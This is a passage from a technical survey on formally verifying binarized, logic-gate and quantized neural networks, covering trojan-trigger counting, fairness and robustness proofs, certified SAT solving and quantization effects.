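A trojan is a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, that an attacker trains a network to answer with a class of the attacker's choice. Attackers usually measure success on test images with the trigger stamped on. Baluta and colleagues instead fixed the trigger and counted how many of the possible bit patterns for the other 96 pixels made the network give the attacker's class. The two measures can differ widely. In one network the trigger worked on 77.70 percent of the stamped test images but only about 0.19 percent of the bit patterns. In another it worked on 11.96 percent of the test images and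 25.39 percent of the bit patterns.

Nearly all of the 2^96 patterns look like noise, so the test images are a better guide to what happens when someone puts a sticker on a real digit. The count is more useful for finding out what the network learned, because a high share means the trigger alone largely decides the answer, while a low share means the trigger works only with something that looks like a digit.

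The fairness experiments used networks that predict from 66 bits of census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The fairness property compares the predictions for two people who differ in only one attribute. Changing the attribute changed the prediction for about 19 percent of all possible inputs, averaged over four networks and three attributes (marital status, gender and race). The direction of the change varied between networks. In the network with a single hidden layer, changing "Female" to "Male" raised the predicted income for 9.13 percent of inputs and lowered it for 2.07 percent. In the largest network, the same change raised it for 5.84 percent and lowered it for 10.19 percent. The paper's text and table are inconsistent on marital status. According to the text, changing "Married" to "Divorced" raises the prediction, but in the table the prediction mostly falls.

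NPAQ estimated the shares for "higher", "lower" and "unchanged" in separate runs, so their sum is a rough test of accuracy. The sum should be 100 percent, and it is between 98.4 and 103.1 percent in all twelve cases. The estimates are probably off by much less than a factor of 1.8.

All these counts treat every combination of bits as equally likely, including combinations that describe people who could not exist. Baluta and colleagues leave weighted counting, which could give realistic inputs more influence, to future work.

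Random sampling is a simpler way to estimate such shares, and it needs no solver. For the smallest trojan share in the paper, 0.15 percent, a sample of 100,000 random inputs would contain about 150 such cases, and the estimate would typically be off by 8 percent of its value. Baluta and colleagues reply that sampling is unreliable for rare events. If one input in a trillion fails, 100,000 samples will almost certainly miss it, while the counter's guarantee is the same for any share. The counter can also return an exact zero. But most of the shares they publish are large enough for sampling, so their case studies do not demonstrate this advantage.

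### Exact counts from decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram (BDD), which ABC tried without success in its industrial proof, makes counting easy once someone has built it. For the toy neuron it has four nodes. The root tests x₁, two nodes test x₂ (one for each value of x₁), and one node tests x₃. One can count from the bottom up:

- The x₃ node needs one more 1, so one of its two inputs makes the neuron fire.
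- If x₁ = 0, both remaining inputs must be 1, which gives 1 case out of 4.
- If x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 is enough whatever x₃ is (2 cases), and x₂ = 0 leads to the x₃ node (1 case), which gives 3 out of 4.
- The root adds the two results, 1 + 3 = 4 out of 8.

Each node takes one addition, so the time is proportional to the size of the diagram. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020), Shi, Shih and colleagues use this property to compute a network's average robustness over its whole input space. The robustness of an input is the smallest number of bit flips that changes its class. In their case study, two networks trained on the same digits were both very accurate but differed widely in robustness.

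Building the diagram is difficult. A single neuron that fires when at least k of n inputs are true needs only about (n − k) · k nodes, but combining neurons can make the diagram much larger. In *BDD4BNN*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tried to cover all inputs at once. A network with 16 inputs and 32 hidden neurons took 0.78 seconds. One with 36 inputs and 25 hidden neurons took three hours and needed 153 million nodes, and one with 64 inputs did not finish in eight hours. In *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023) build smaller diagrams for neurons whose sums stay well away from the threshold. Their method goes through all 2^n combinations of a neuron's inputs, so it suits neurons with few inputs.

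Diagrams work better for the neighbourhood of a single image. For a network with 784 inputs and 180 hidden neurons, Zhang and colleagues needed four minutes on average to cover all the images within six flips, about 3 × 10^14 of them. They also counted how many failures fell into each wrong class. In the same network, all misclassified images within two flips of their sample 5 were classified as 3. A designer could use such a result to separate harmless confusions from dangerous ones.

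Zhang and colleagues compared their exact counts with NPAQ's estimates on 115 queries. The estimate was within the guaranteed factor of 1.8 of the exact count for 89 of them, or 77 percent. The guarantee is for at least 80 percent, and a gap this small could be chance. Still, judging by the fairness sums, NPAQ's errors seemed much smaller. The two tools may also have treated some inputs differently, for example when two classes tie.

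Two tables in *BDD4BNN* give conflicting results for the exact method. For the network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, one table lists the average share of failures within four flips as 97.08 percent. The other lists a share of at most 3 percent for four of the ten images, so the average could not exceed about 68 percent. One of the tables must be wrong, but a reader can't tell which.

### A proof format for neurons

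*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, that produces a checkable proof of its answers. It extends the program that the fortiss group used and, like MiniSatCS, represents each neuron as a single constraint. MiniSatCS cannot produce such a proof because standard proof formats have no step for a constraint that covers a whole neuron.

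Yang and colleagues added such a step. It derives an ordinary clause from one neuron and any values already known. In their example, the neuron is

x₄ ⇔ (x₁ + NOT x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2).

The formula also contains the clauses (x₁ OR NOT x₂), (NOT x₁ OR x₃) and (NOT x₄), and the XOR constraint x₁ ⊕ NOT x₂ ⊕ NOT x₃ = 1. The proof that it has no solution takes seven steps:

| New clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| NOT x₁ OR NOT x₃ | The neuron does not fire, so x₁ and x₃ cannot both be 1 |
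| x₂ OR NOT x₃ | The neuron does not fire, so NOT x₂ and x₃ cannot both be 1 |
| NOT x₃ | x₃ = 1 would force x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, against (x₁ OR NOT x₂) |
| NOT x₁ | x₃ is 0, and (NOT x₁ OR x₃) must hold |
| NOT x₂ | x₁ is 0, and (x₁ OR NOT x₂) must hold |
| x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃ | With all three at 0, the XOR is 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 instead of 1 |
| Empty clause | All three variables are 0, so the clause x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃ fails |

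To check a step, a program assumes the opposite of the new clause and checks whether this leads to a contradiction. For the top row, it sets x₁ and x₃ to 1 and counts two true literals. The neuron would then have to fire, but x₄ is 0. The program doesn't need to search for the steps because the solver has already found them.

A helper program first fills in details that the solver leaves out. A bug in this program cannot produce a false verdict, because the final checker rechecks every step. Yang and colleagues wrote the checker in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a machine-checked proof of correctness. They proved that the checker is correct down to its machine code, so users need not trust its source code or the compiler.

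The tests of the solver and checker used the 960 robustness queries of Baluta and colleagues. The comparison covers only the 125 UNSAT queries, because the others have counterexamples, which need no certificate. Each program had 500 seconds per query.

| Solver and checker | How it represents a neuron | Proved UNSAT | Proof checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL with cake_lpr | Clauses | 77 | 77 |
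| RoundingSat with VeriPB | Weighted sums | 123 | 67 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN with its own checker | Whole neuron | 125 | 124 |

CaDiCaL was limited by how many instances it could solve. RoundingSat solved nearly every instance, but its checker ran out of time on almost half of the proofs. A format that matches the solver's reasoning therefore helps with both solving and proof checking.

Running benchmarks through the proof checker also exposed a bug in CryptoMiniSat-BNN. The solver stores every neuron in the form "at least k of these literals are true". When a neuron does not fire, the solver rewrites the condition with every literal negated. For the toy neuron, "fewer than two of x₁, x₂, x₃" becomes "at least two of NOT x₁, NOT x₂, NOT x₃". The code changed the literals but not the list of events that update the running count, so the solver counted the wrong values and drew wrong conclusions.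 Yang and colleagues say the bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

### Certified counts

The same solver can support ApproxMC because it handles XOR constraints and neurons together. A certificate for a count records how many XOR constraints the counter added, lists the remaining solutions and includes an UNSAT proof that no others exist. Within 5,000 seconds per query, the new counter and its checker certified 827 of the 960 counts (86 percent). The clause-based version certified 41 (4 percent), although it produced estimates for 663.

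The gap comes mostly from the size of the certificates. Each listed solution has to include the value of every variable, and the clause encoding adds a huge number of helper variables that aren't needed when neurons are kept whole. Without producing certificates, the new counter completed 868 counts, relatively few more than with them.

Certification does not change the tolerance. With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, a certified estimate may still be off by a factor of up to 1.8, and there is up to a 20 percent chance that it is off by more. The certificate confirms that the counter calculated correctly with the constraints it drew, but not that it drew them at random. A broken random number generator could therefore undermine the guarantee without making any certificate invalid.

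### From the weights to the verdict

An UNSAT proof concerns the formula that the solver received. Several steps come before it:

| Step | Program | Protection against errors |
|---|---|---|
| Turning weights and batch normalization into thresholds | Encoding script | Review and testing |
| Writing the network and the property as a formula | Encoding script, or the fortiss tool, Yosys and ABC | Review and testing |
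| Finding the verdict | SAT solver | Proof certificate |
| Checking the certificate | Proof checker | Machine-checked proof of the checker |

The upper two rows are the weak part. NPAQ consists of 4,600 lines of Python and C++ and uses an outside library to write the clauses. Baluta and colleagues proved on paper that their encoding preserves counts, but the proof does not cover the code. The fortiss route also depends on Yosys and ABC translating the circuit correctly, and ABC has returned some wrong counterexamples in competition.

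Mistakes at this stage are easy to make. The formula x = 2b − 1 converts a bit b, which is 0 or 1, to a value x, which is −1 or +1. Baluta and colleagues use it correctly in their worked example but swap the two variables in their general description. Their results don't appear to depend on the misprint. The same mistake in a script would produce a formula for a different network, and the checker would still accept a valid proof about that formula.

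Users can test the translation by setting the formula's inputs to the pixel values of a real image and comparing the result with the network's answer. A few thousand images would probably reveal a reversed weight or a wrong pixel order, though perhaps not an error that affects one threshold in rare cases. Users can also check a failure count by comparing the estimate with the share of failures in a random sample, unless failures are too rare to appear in it.

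Keeping neurons whole also makes the translation easier to check. In the input format of Yang and colleagues, the example neuron is the single line `b 1 -2 3 0 2 4 0`, which lists the three literals, a separating 0, the threshold 2, the output variable 4 and a closing 0. A short independent program could compare the trained weights with such lines one by one. After Yosys and ABC turn the same neuron into gates and clauses, no single line corresponds to it, and the comparison becomes a separate verification problem.

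## Logic gate networks: fairness and robustness over all inputs

Training a logic gate network produces gates directly, so the network needs no translation from neurons to gates. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen et al., 2022) introduced the method to make networks run fast. The trained network is a netlist, a list of gates and the wires between them, which is the kind of input circuit checkers are made for.

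### Learning the gates

Each gate has two inputs, chosen at random from the previous layer's signals before training and then fixed. Training only determines which function each gate computes. There are 16 possible functions, because a gate can output 0 or 1 for each of the four combinations of its inputs. They include AND, OR, XOR, constants and functions that pass one input through.

Training works by small adjustments, but there is nothing halfway between an AND gate and an OR gate. During training, the signals are therefore numbers between 0 and 1, treated as probabilities. If two independent inputs are 1 with probabilities a and b, AND becomes ab and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. Each gate computes a mixture of all 16 functions gᵢ, with weights pᵢ that depend on 16 trainable numbers zᵢ:

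f(a, b) = Σᵢ pᵢ · gᵢ(a, b), where pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, and the gate is 70 percent AND, 20 percent OR and 10 percent XOR. These functions give 0.72, 0.98 and 0.26, so the gate outputs about 0.73. After training, the program hardens the network by keeping only the function with the largest weight in each gate, here AND. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) found that by the end of training, hardening reduces accuracy very little. Hardening doesn't weaken a proof, because the verifier works on the hardened network, which is also the one in use.

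The last layer consists of equal-sized blocks of gates, one per class. A class's score is the number of gates in its block that output 1, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

A hardened gate needs at most four clauses, one for each row of its truth table, so a network with 900 gates needs at most 3,600. Narodytska and colleagues needed 5 million on average for a BNN with 500 hidden neurons. A gate computes much less than a neuron, but the main reason for the difference is that a logic gate network counts bits only once, at the end. The circuit before the count is also shallow. With three layers of two-input gates, each output bit depends on at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 input bits.

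### Properties over pairs of inputs

Kresse and colleagues verified two properties that cover the whole input space, global robustness and global fairness. Both have the same form. For a confidence threshold κ, a network f has the property if

for all x, x′: similar(x, x′) AND conf(x) > κ ⇒ f(x) = f(x′).

The confidence conf(x) is the winning class's score divided by the total score of all classes. The two properties differ in what counts as similar:

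- **Global robustness:** each numeric feature differs by at most ε steps, and all categorical features are equal.
- **Global fairness:** the same holds for the non-sensitive features, while the sensitive attribute, such as gender, differs.

A counterexample is a pair of inputs. Neither has to be wrong by itself, so no correct labels are needed.

A toy loan network illustrates the effect of the threshold. It reads income as two bits t₁t₂ (00 for low, 10 for medium, 11 for high) and the applicant's sex as one bit s. The output bits for granting the loan are t₁, t₂ and (t₁ AND s), and those for refusing it are NOT t₁, NOT t₂ and NOT s.

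| Income | s | Score for granting | Score for refusing | Decision | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 | 3 | refuse | 1 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 2 | refuse | 1 |
| Medium | 0 | 1 | 2 | refuse | 2/3 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 1 | grant | 2/3 |
| High | 0 | 2 | 1 | grant | 2/3 |
| High | 1 | 3 | 0 | grant | 1 |

Changing s alone changes the decision only at medium income, where the confidence is 2/3. The network is therefore globally fair for κ = 2/3 and above, but not below. Robustness to a one-step change in income fails for every κ below 1, because with s = 1 the network refuses a low-income applicant with confidence 1 but grants the loan at medium income. At κ = 1, the property holds only because no confidence can exceed 1.

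### Two copies in one formula

The formula contains the network twice, once for x and once for x′. Numeric features use a thermometer code, which has one bit per threshold, set to 1 if the number reaches it, like the income bits above. Categorical features have one bit per category, and exactly one of them is 1. The formula has to enforce both codes, because otherwise the solver could return someone who belongs to two categories of the same feature, or whose income reaches the upper threshold but not the lower one.

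Let V and V′ be the codes of one number in the two inputs, with bits numbered from 0. They are at most ε steps apart if

V[k] ⇒ V′[k − ε] and V′[k] ⇒ V[k − ε] for every k ≥ ε.

With ε = 1, the codes 1110 and 1100 pass. The codes 1110 and 1000 fail, because bit 2 of the first is 1 while bit 1 of the second is 0.

The fortiss group also tried sorting networks, which move the ones to the front of each class's block of output bits. Class c then scores at least as high as class d if c's sorted block has a one in every position where d's does. Sorting all output bits together gives the total score. The confidence condition requires that if the total is at least i, some class has more than iκ ones. With κ = 0.75 and a total of 8, the winning class needs at least 7 ones.

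The last condition is that the two copies choose different classes, but the published formula does not enforce it. The formula gives each class c a variable w_c for the first copy and w′_c for the second. If a variable is true, class c must win in that copy, and w_c and w′_c may not both be true. But nothing requires any of these variables to be true, so a solver could set them all to false and return two inputs with the same answer. Adding one clause per copy that requires at least one of its variables to be true fixes this. The program that Kresse and colleagues ran must have contained something equivalent, because the printed formula is always satisfiable at thresholds that some input exceeds, and they report UNSAT verdicts at such thresholds. The formula also resolves ties in favour of the later class, so the software that runs the network has to do the same.

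If a threshold κ is safe, every higher one is too, because fewer predictions exceed it. Kresse and colleagues could therefore use binary search to narrow the smallest safe κ to an interval of 0.05. This takes four SAT queries if the search starts with the range from 0.5 to 1.

### Results on five datasets

| Dataset | Prediction | People | Categorical features | Numeric features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
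| German Credit | credit risk | 1,000 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Adult | income | 46,033 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Law School | bar exam result | 21,982 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| COMPAS | risk of reoffending | 60,798 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Adult, five classes | income bracket | 195,665 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each, and Kresse and colleagues trained five for every size and dataset. They divided each numeric feature into at most 20 buckets, or 5 for German Credit. They used Kissat, a general-purpose SAT solver, with a time limit of eight hours.

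The fairness queries used ε = 0, so only the sensitive attribute could change. With gender or ethnicity as that attribute, the search finished for every network on four of the datasets. On German Credit, it generally finished only for networks with up to 100 gates per layer. For gender, it also finished for one network with 150 gates per layer, but for none of the larger ones. Single queries took less than 10 seconds each on a COMPAS network with 300 gates per layer and a German Credit network with 50.

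Kresse and colleagues plot the thresholds instead of listing them. As the networks grew, the smallest safe κ stayed the same or fell for ethnicity, but sometimes rose for gender. In the fairness searches, they also checked that at least one input reaches the reported confidence, because the property holds trivially if none does. Some of the robustness results fail this check. On Adult with ε = 4 or 5, no input reaches the threshold found, so the property holds only trivially, as in the toy example at κ = 1. With five income classes, some networks do have inputs that reach the threshold.

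German Credit has the fewest people but was the hardest to verify. The number of people matters for training, but the solver has to cover all possible inputs. The paper doesn't give the number of categories per feature, but if each had four, German Credit would have 5⁴ × 4¹² valid inputs, about 10 billion. Adult, even with ten categories per feature, would have at most 20³ × 10⁴, or 80 million. A program could run a network of 900 gates on all of Adult's inputs and compare the pairs that differ only in gender. This would provide an independent check on the solver, and some of these cases may not need a solver at all.

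Much of the difficulty comes from the count at the end. On Adult, enlarging the output layer while keeping the other layers at 150 gates made verification much slower, but enlarging the other layers instead had little effect. This fits the size of the sorting networks. A standard design for 128 bits has 1,471 comparators of two gates each, so sorting two classes of that size takes about 5,900 gates, compared with 900 in the largest network itself. The larger output layer also gave better accuracy, 83.4 percent compared with 82.6 percent for the best network with a 150-gate output layer.

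It is difficult to compare verifiers because they were tested on different networks. According to Kresse and colleagues, Biswas and Rajan (2023) obtained only counterexamples and timeouts on floating-point networks of similar accuracy for Adult and German Credit. But Biswas and Rajan used no confidence threshold, so their property was harder to satisfy. A 2024 method by Athavale and colleagues uses a threshold, but it approximates the confidence and can return false counterexamples. Kresse and colleagues could not reproduce its running times and left them out.

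### What the fairness proof leaves out

The fairness property compares inputs that differ only in the sensitive attribute. In real data, gender is correlated with occupation, working hours and marital status, and a network can use these to treat men and women differently. A network that ignores the gender bits is still globally fair at every threshold, however it uses the other features, so deleting the gender column guarantees global fairness without a solver.

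The German Credit network with 50 gates per layer was fair with respect to age at every threshold, but this may be because it hardly uses age. Its first layer has only 100 inputs, connected at random. The paper doesn't examine how much the network uses age.

The threshold is a second limitation. In the toy network, a proof at κ = 2/3 covers predictions for three of the six kinds of applicant. It leaves out the medium-income applicants, for whom sex determines the outcome. In general, people close to the boundary between two classes tend to get low-confidence predictions, and a small bias matters most for them. Kresse and colleagues confirm that at least one input reaches the threshold, but they don't report what share of real people does. A proof that covers 90 percent of applicants would be far more useful than one that covers 1 percent, and running the network on the test data would measure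 that share.

Counterexamples need similar care, because the solver may return a combination of features that no person has, such as a teenager with a doctorate. The unweighted counts of Baluta and colleagues can also include such combinations.

### Truth-table networks

Before this work on pairs of inputs, *Truth Table Net* (Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues, 2024) verified local robustness on a related kind of network. Its building block is a filter that reads at most 16 bits and outputs one. The filter is a small conventional network with real-valued weights, so the usual training methods work. After training, a program runs the filter on all its possible inputs, at most 65,536, and records the outputs in a truth table. For filters with up to 12 input bits, a standard algorithm then finds the smallest equivalent CNF.

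In their example, the filter has four input bits and 20 weights. On the input 0001, its first layer produces 3, 4, −3 and 3 at the position that includes the last bit. The activation function replaces −3 with 0. The second layer adds −5 × 3 and 4 × 4, which gives 1, and because the sum is positive the filter outputs 1. The other 15 inputs all give 0, so the filter is equivalent to

NOT x₀ AND NOT x₁ AND NOT x₂ AND x₃.

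Once the table replaces the filter in use as well, rounding errors in the original sums no longer matter.

The verified networks had nine-bit filters and a final layer with one-bit weights. Benamira and colleagues used MiniCard, a SAT solver that handles counts directly. They compared their results with those for the BNNs of Jia and Rinard:

| Task and limit on each pixel's change | Truth tables: accuracy | Truth tables: proved | Truth tables: time | BNN: accuracy | BNN: proved | BNN: time |
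|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.33% | 95.12% | 0.012 s | 97.46% | 91.68% | 0.112 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.43% | 66.24% | 0.065 s | 96.36% | 77.59% | 0.118 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.23% | 32.32% | 0.06 s | 47.35% | 30.49% | 0.175 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.13% | 21.08% | 0.04 s | 35.00% | 22.55% | 0.178 s |

The truth-table networks are provably robust more often for the narrow limits and less often for the wide ones. The loss on MNIST is 11 percentage points, though Benamira and colleagues call the loss slight.

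Benamira and colleagues also report that verification was 1,250 to 1,600 times faster than with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for conventional networks. On MNIST, α,β-CROWN took 96 seconds on average and timed out on 13 percent of the queries, while their method took 0.06 seconds and had no timeouts. As they acknowledge, the two methods verified different networks, so the gap shows the benefit of choosing an architecture that is easy to verify.

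### Larger networks

Random wiring works poorly for images because it ignores the relationships between neighbouring pixels. Petersen and colleagues therefore built convolutional networks, which apply the same small tree of gates to each patch of the image. Their largest network reached 86.29 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 61 million gates.

Since then, several groups have reduced the number of gates by learning the wiring as well. Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2025) exceeded 98 percent accuracy on MNIST with 8,000 gates in *A Method for Optimizing Connections in Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, and *LILogic Net* (2025) reports 97.96 percent with 4,000. In *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) replaced the trees with single gates and reached 72.09 percent on CIFAR-10 with 1.09 million operations. A tree-based network they trained for comparison reached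 71.37 percent with 3.66 million.

| Network | Task | Accuracy | Gates | Verified property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kresse and colleagues, largest | Tabular data | about 83% on Adult | 900 | Global fairness and robustness |
| *LILogic Net*, small | MNIST | 97.96% | 4,000 | None reported |
| Wang and colleagues, large | CIFAR-10 | 72.09% | 1.09 million | None reported |
| Petersen and colleagues, largest | CIFAR-10 | 86.29% | 61 million | None reported |

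The papers count gates slightly differently, but this accounts for little of the gap. The small MNIST networks would be a natural next step, since they have only four to nine times as many gates as the largest networks Kresse and colleagues verified. Local robustness would probably be the easier property to start with, because it fixes most of the input.

### Shrinking the circuits, with and without ABC

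None of these papers reports using ABC. An older project, *Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks* (2020), used ABC to remove redundancy from logic learned from data, but its purpose was not verification. Petersen and colleagues wrote their own simplification tool, which reduced their large MNIST network by 78 percent, from 3,216,128 gates to 697,758. This is not comparable to the 23 percent reduction in ABC's README demonstration, because Petersen and colleagues start training with nearly every gate set to pass one input through, and the many gates that never change are easy to remove.

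The results table lists 1.27 million gates for the same network. The difference matches the size of the adders that compute the class scores, at about seven gates for each of roughly 82,000 output bits. These adders thus make up almost half of the simplified circuit.

The best evidence on what SAT sweeping could add comes from *Scalable Interconnect Learning in Boolean Networks* by Kresse, Yu and Lampert (2025). They used the solver Z3 instead of ABC to find gates in the same layer that compute the same function, then merged them. The networks had three layers of 12,000 gates and classified CIFAR-10 images. The table starts with the networks after unconnected gates were removed.

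| Layers with learned wiring | Accuracy | Gates before merging | Gates after merging | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 32,058 | 31,897 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 33,575 | 31,774 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 55.6% | 35,514 | 31,436 | 11.5% |

Merging mostly removed duplicate gates that learning the deeper wiring had created, and all three networks ended at about the same size. ABC might remove more gates, because it also compares gates in different layers and rewrites small groups of them. But like the Z3 check, a plain sweep merges only gates that agree on every bit pattern, including invalid ones. If t₁ and t₂ are neighbouring bits of a thermometer code, t₁ AND t₂ equals t₂ on valid inputs, because t₂ can be 1 only when t₁ is 1. A plain sweep would not merge the two, because they differ on the invalid code 01. Adding the rules of the code to the circuit would allow the sweep to merge such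 gates.

ABC looks more promising for the fairness formula. With ε = 0, the two copies have the same values on all non-sensitive features and can share those input wires. Structural hashing would then merge every pair of corresponding gates that doesn't depend on the sensitive attribute. If gender took up 2 of 80 input bits, on average at most about a fifth of a three-layer network's output bits would depend on it, and the rest would be identical in both copies. Kissat may detect some of these equalities itself, so an experiment would be needed to show how much time ABC saves. The benefit would be smaller for robustness, because all the numeric features may differ between the copies.

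ABC could also check that a chip design computes the same function as the network it was made from. Fieldhouse and Tang (2026), in *Silicon Aware Neural Networks*, converted an MNIST network with 18 layers of 4,000 gates into a chip layout, replacing each gate with one or two standard components. They checked the resulting netlist only by simulation. A full equivalence check should be relatively easy for SAT sweeping, because nearly every gate in the trained network has a direct counterpart in the netlist.

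## Quantized networks with several bits per number

BNNs and logic gate networks use one bit per signal. Networks on phones, cameras and other small devices usually use integers with a few more bits, typically 8. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) point out in *QVIP* that Google's TensorFlow Lite supports 8-bit weights and that Tesla designed its self-driving chip mainly for 8-bit networks. Such a quantized network is still a combinational circuit, so a miter and a SAT solver can verify it exactly, but the circuit is much larger.

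### A neuron with 8-bit numbers

To quantize a number u, one chooses a number of fractional bits F, multiplies u by 2^F, rounds the result to an integer and clamps it. Clamping replaces any value outside the available range with the nearest end of the range:

û = clamp(round(2^F · u), lowest, highest)

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, 1.2345 is converted to a signed four-bit number with two fractional bits. Multiplying it by 4 gives 4.938, which rounds to the integer 5 and represents 5/4 = 1.25. The stored integer must be between −8 and 7, so 2.5, which scales to 10, would be stored as 7 and represent 1.75.

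Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, describe a quantized neuron as

output = clamp(b + int(2^−F · (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)), 0, highest).

The product of two numbers with F fractional bits has 2F fractional bits, so the neuron divides the sum by 2^F, and int drops the remaining fraction. The lower limit of 0 has the same effect as ReLU.

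Suppose F = 4, the weights are 0.375 and 0.3, and the bias is 0.5. Multiplying these by 16 and rounding gives 6, 5 and 8. The inputs are integers from 0 to 255. Since the weights are fixed, the circuit needs no general multiplier. Doubling a binary number moves its bits one place to the left, which takes only wires, so 6x = 4x + 2x and 5x = 4x + x need one addition each.

| Step | Value for x₁ = 100, x₂ = 37 | Bits needed for any input | Gates |
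|---|---|---|---|
| 6x₁ = 4x₁ + 2x₁ | 600 | 11 | 34 |
| 5x₂ = 4x₂ + x₂ | 185 | 11 | 31 |
| Add the products | 785 | 12 | 47 |
| Divide by 16, drop the fraction | 49 | 8 | 0 |
| Add the bias, 8 | 57 | 8 | 7 |
| Clamp to 0–255 | 57 | 8 | 0 |

The total is 119 gates, not counting inverters, or about 60 per input, compared with about five for a binarized input. The weights 5 and 6 also need relatively few gates, because each has only two ones in binary. A weight of 85 has four and needs three additions. Larger layers also need wider sums. A product of two B-bit numbers can take 2B bits, and adding k products takes about log₂ k more, so a neuron with 784 8-bit inputs and weights needs a 26-bit sum. A typical 8-bit weight in such a layer takes roughly 200 gates, 40 times as many as in a BNN.

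Clamping is free in this example because the result can never exceed 183. In general it takes two comparisons and a selection.

Rounding takes few gates but is easy to encode wrongly. Shifting a number right by four bits divides it by 16 and rounds down, so −24 becomes −2. Dropping the fraction from the exact quotient, −1.5, gives −1. Giacobbe and colleagues define their neuron by dropping the fraction but encode it with a shift, so the definition and the encoding can differ by one when the sum is negative. Zhang and colleagues round to the nearest integer. A difference of one can change the result of a close classification, so the encoding has to follow the rounding rule of the device that runs the network. That rule may be hard to find out. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, note that ONNX, the file format most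 verifiers read, has no formal definition of what its operations compute.

### Bit-vector formulas and bit-blasting

Writing all these gates by hand would be tedious. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") accepts formulas about richer objects than single bits, such as bit-vectors, which are integers of a fixed width with the operations of a processor. The example neuron takes three lines:

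s = 6·x₁ + 5·x₂

t = 8 + (s >> 4)

y = 0 if t < 0, 255 if t > 255, otherwise t

Here ">> 4" means a right shift by four bits. As in a miter, the user adds the condition on the inputs and the negation of the property.

The solver may first simplify these equations or look for a counterexample by local search. If that fails, it uses bit-blasting, which replaces every integer with its bits and every operation with a circuit, then converts the gates to CNF for a SAT solver. The circuit is combinational, so ABC could simplify it before the conversion to CNF, but none of the experiments below used ABC.

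The order of additions in the formula affects how hard it is to solve. A processor adds products one at a time, and copying this order puts 784 products in one chain of additions. Giacobbe and colleagues split each sum in half repeatedly, which gives the same total through about ten levels of additions. With the chain, the solver Boolector took a median of 3 hours 25 minutes per query on a 6-bit network and finished no queries within 16 hours at higher precision. With balanced sums, it took 18 minutes at 6 bits and could also handle 10 bits. Three other solvers, Z3, CVC4 and Yices2, failed at 6 bits with both layouts.

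Negative numbers can also slow a solver down. For the small networks in *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe and colleagues rearranged each sum so that it multiplies only non-negative numbers and then does one subtraction. This made the solver Bitwuzla faster.

### Why a verdict holds for one precision only

One might hope to avoid the large circuit by verifying the original real-valued network, or a version with more bits, and assuming that the result carries over. Giacobbe and colleagues show with a tiny network that it may not. One of its outputs comes from three steps: halve the input, subtract the result from 1, and multiply by 3/2. For the input 1.5, dropping whatever does not fit gives these values:

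| Step | Exact | 3 fractional bits | 2 fractional bits | 1 fractional bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Subtract from 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The result is too low with two fractional bits and too high with one. If the threshold separating two classes lies between 0.25 and 0.375, only the two-bit version outputs the other class. A network can therefore lose robustness when precision is reduced and regain it when precision is reduced further.

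They trained a network on MNIST digits with floating-point numbers and then rounded it to between 6 and 10 bits. It had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. They checked 300 test images, allowing every pixel to change by one grey level for the first 200 and by two for the rest. The percentages below cover the 244 images for which every method finished. The real-valued network classified 94.7 percent of these correctly and was robust on 91.4 percent.

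| Bits | Correct | Robust | Only the real-valued network robust | Only the quantized network robust | Median time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% | 18 min |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8 h 58 min |

At 6 bits, a robustness proof for the real-valued network would not hold for the quantized one on a quarter of the images. Lost accuracy probably explains most of these cases, because the table appears to count misclassified images as not robust, and the 6-bit network misclassifies 26.6 percent of the unmodified images. Ordinary testing would reveal this loss. At 9 and 10 bits, the two networks disagree on only one image in each direction, but a proof is supposed to exclude rare failures too.

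A counterexample for the real-valued network may not work on the quantized one either. At 10 bits, both networks were vulnerable on about 20 images. For a fifth of those images, the attack found on the real-valued network did not fool the quantized one. Running the attack on the quantized network reveals this immediately.

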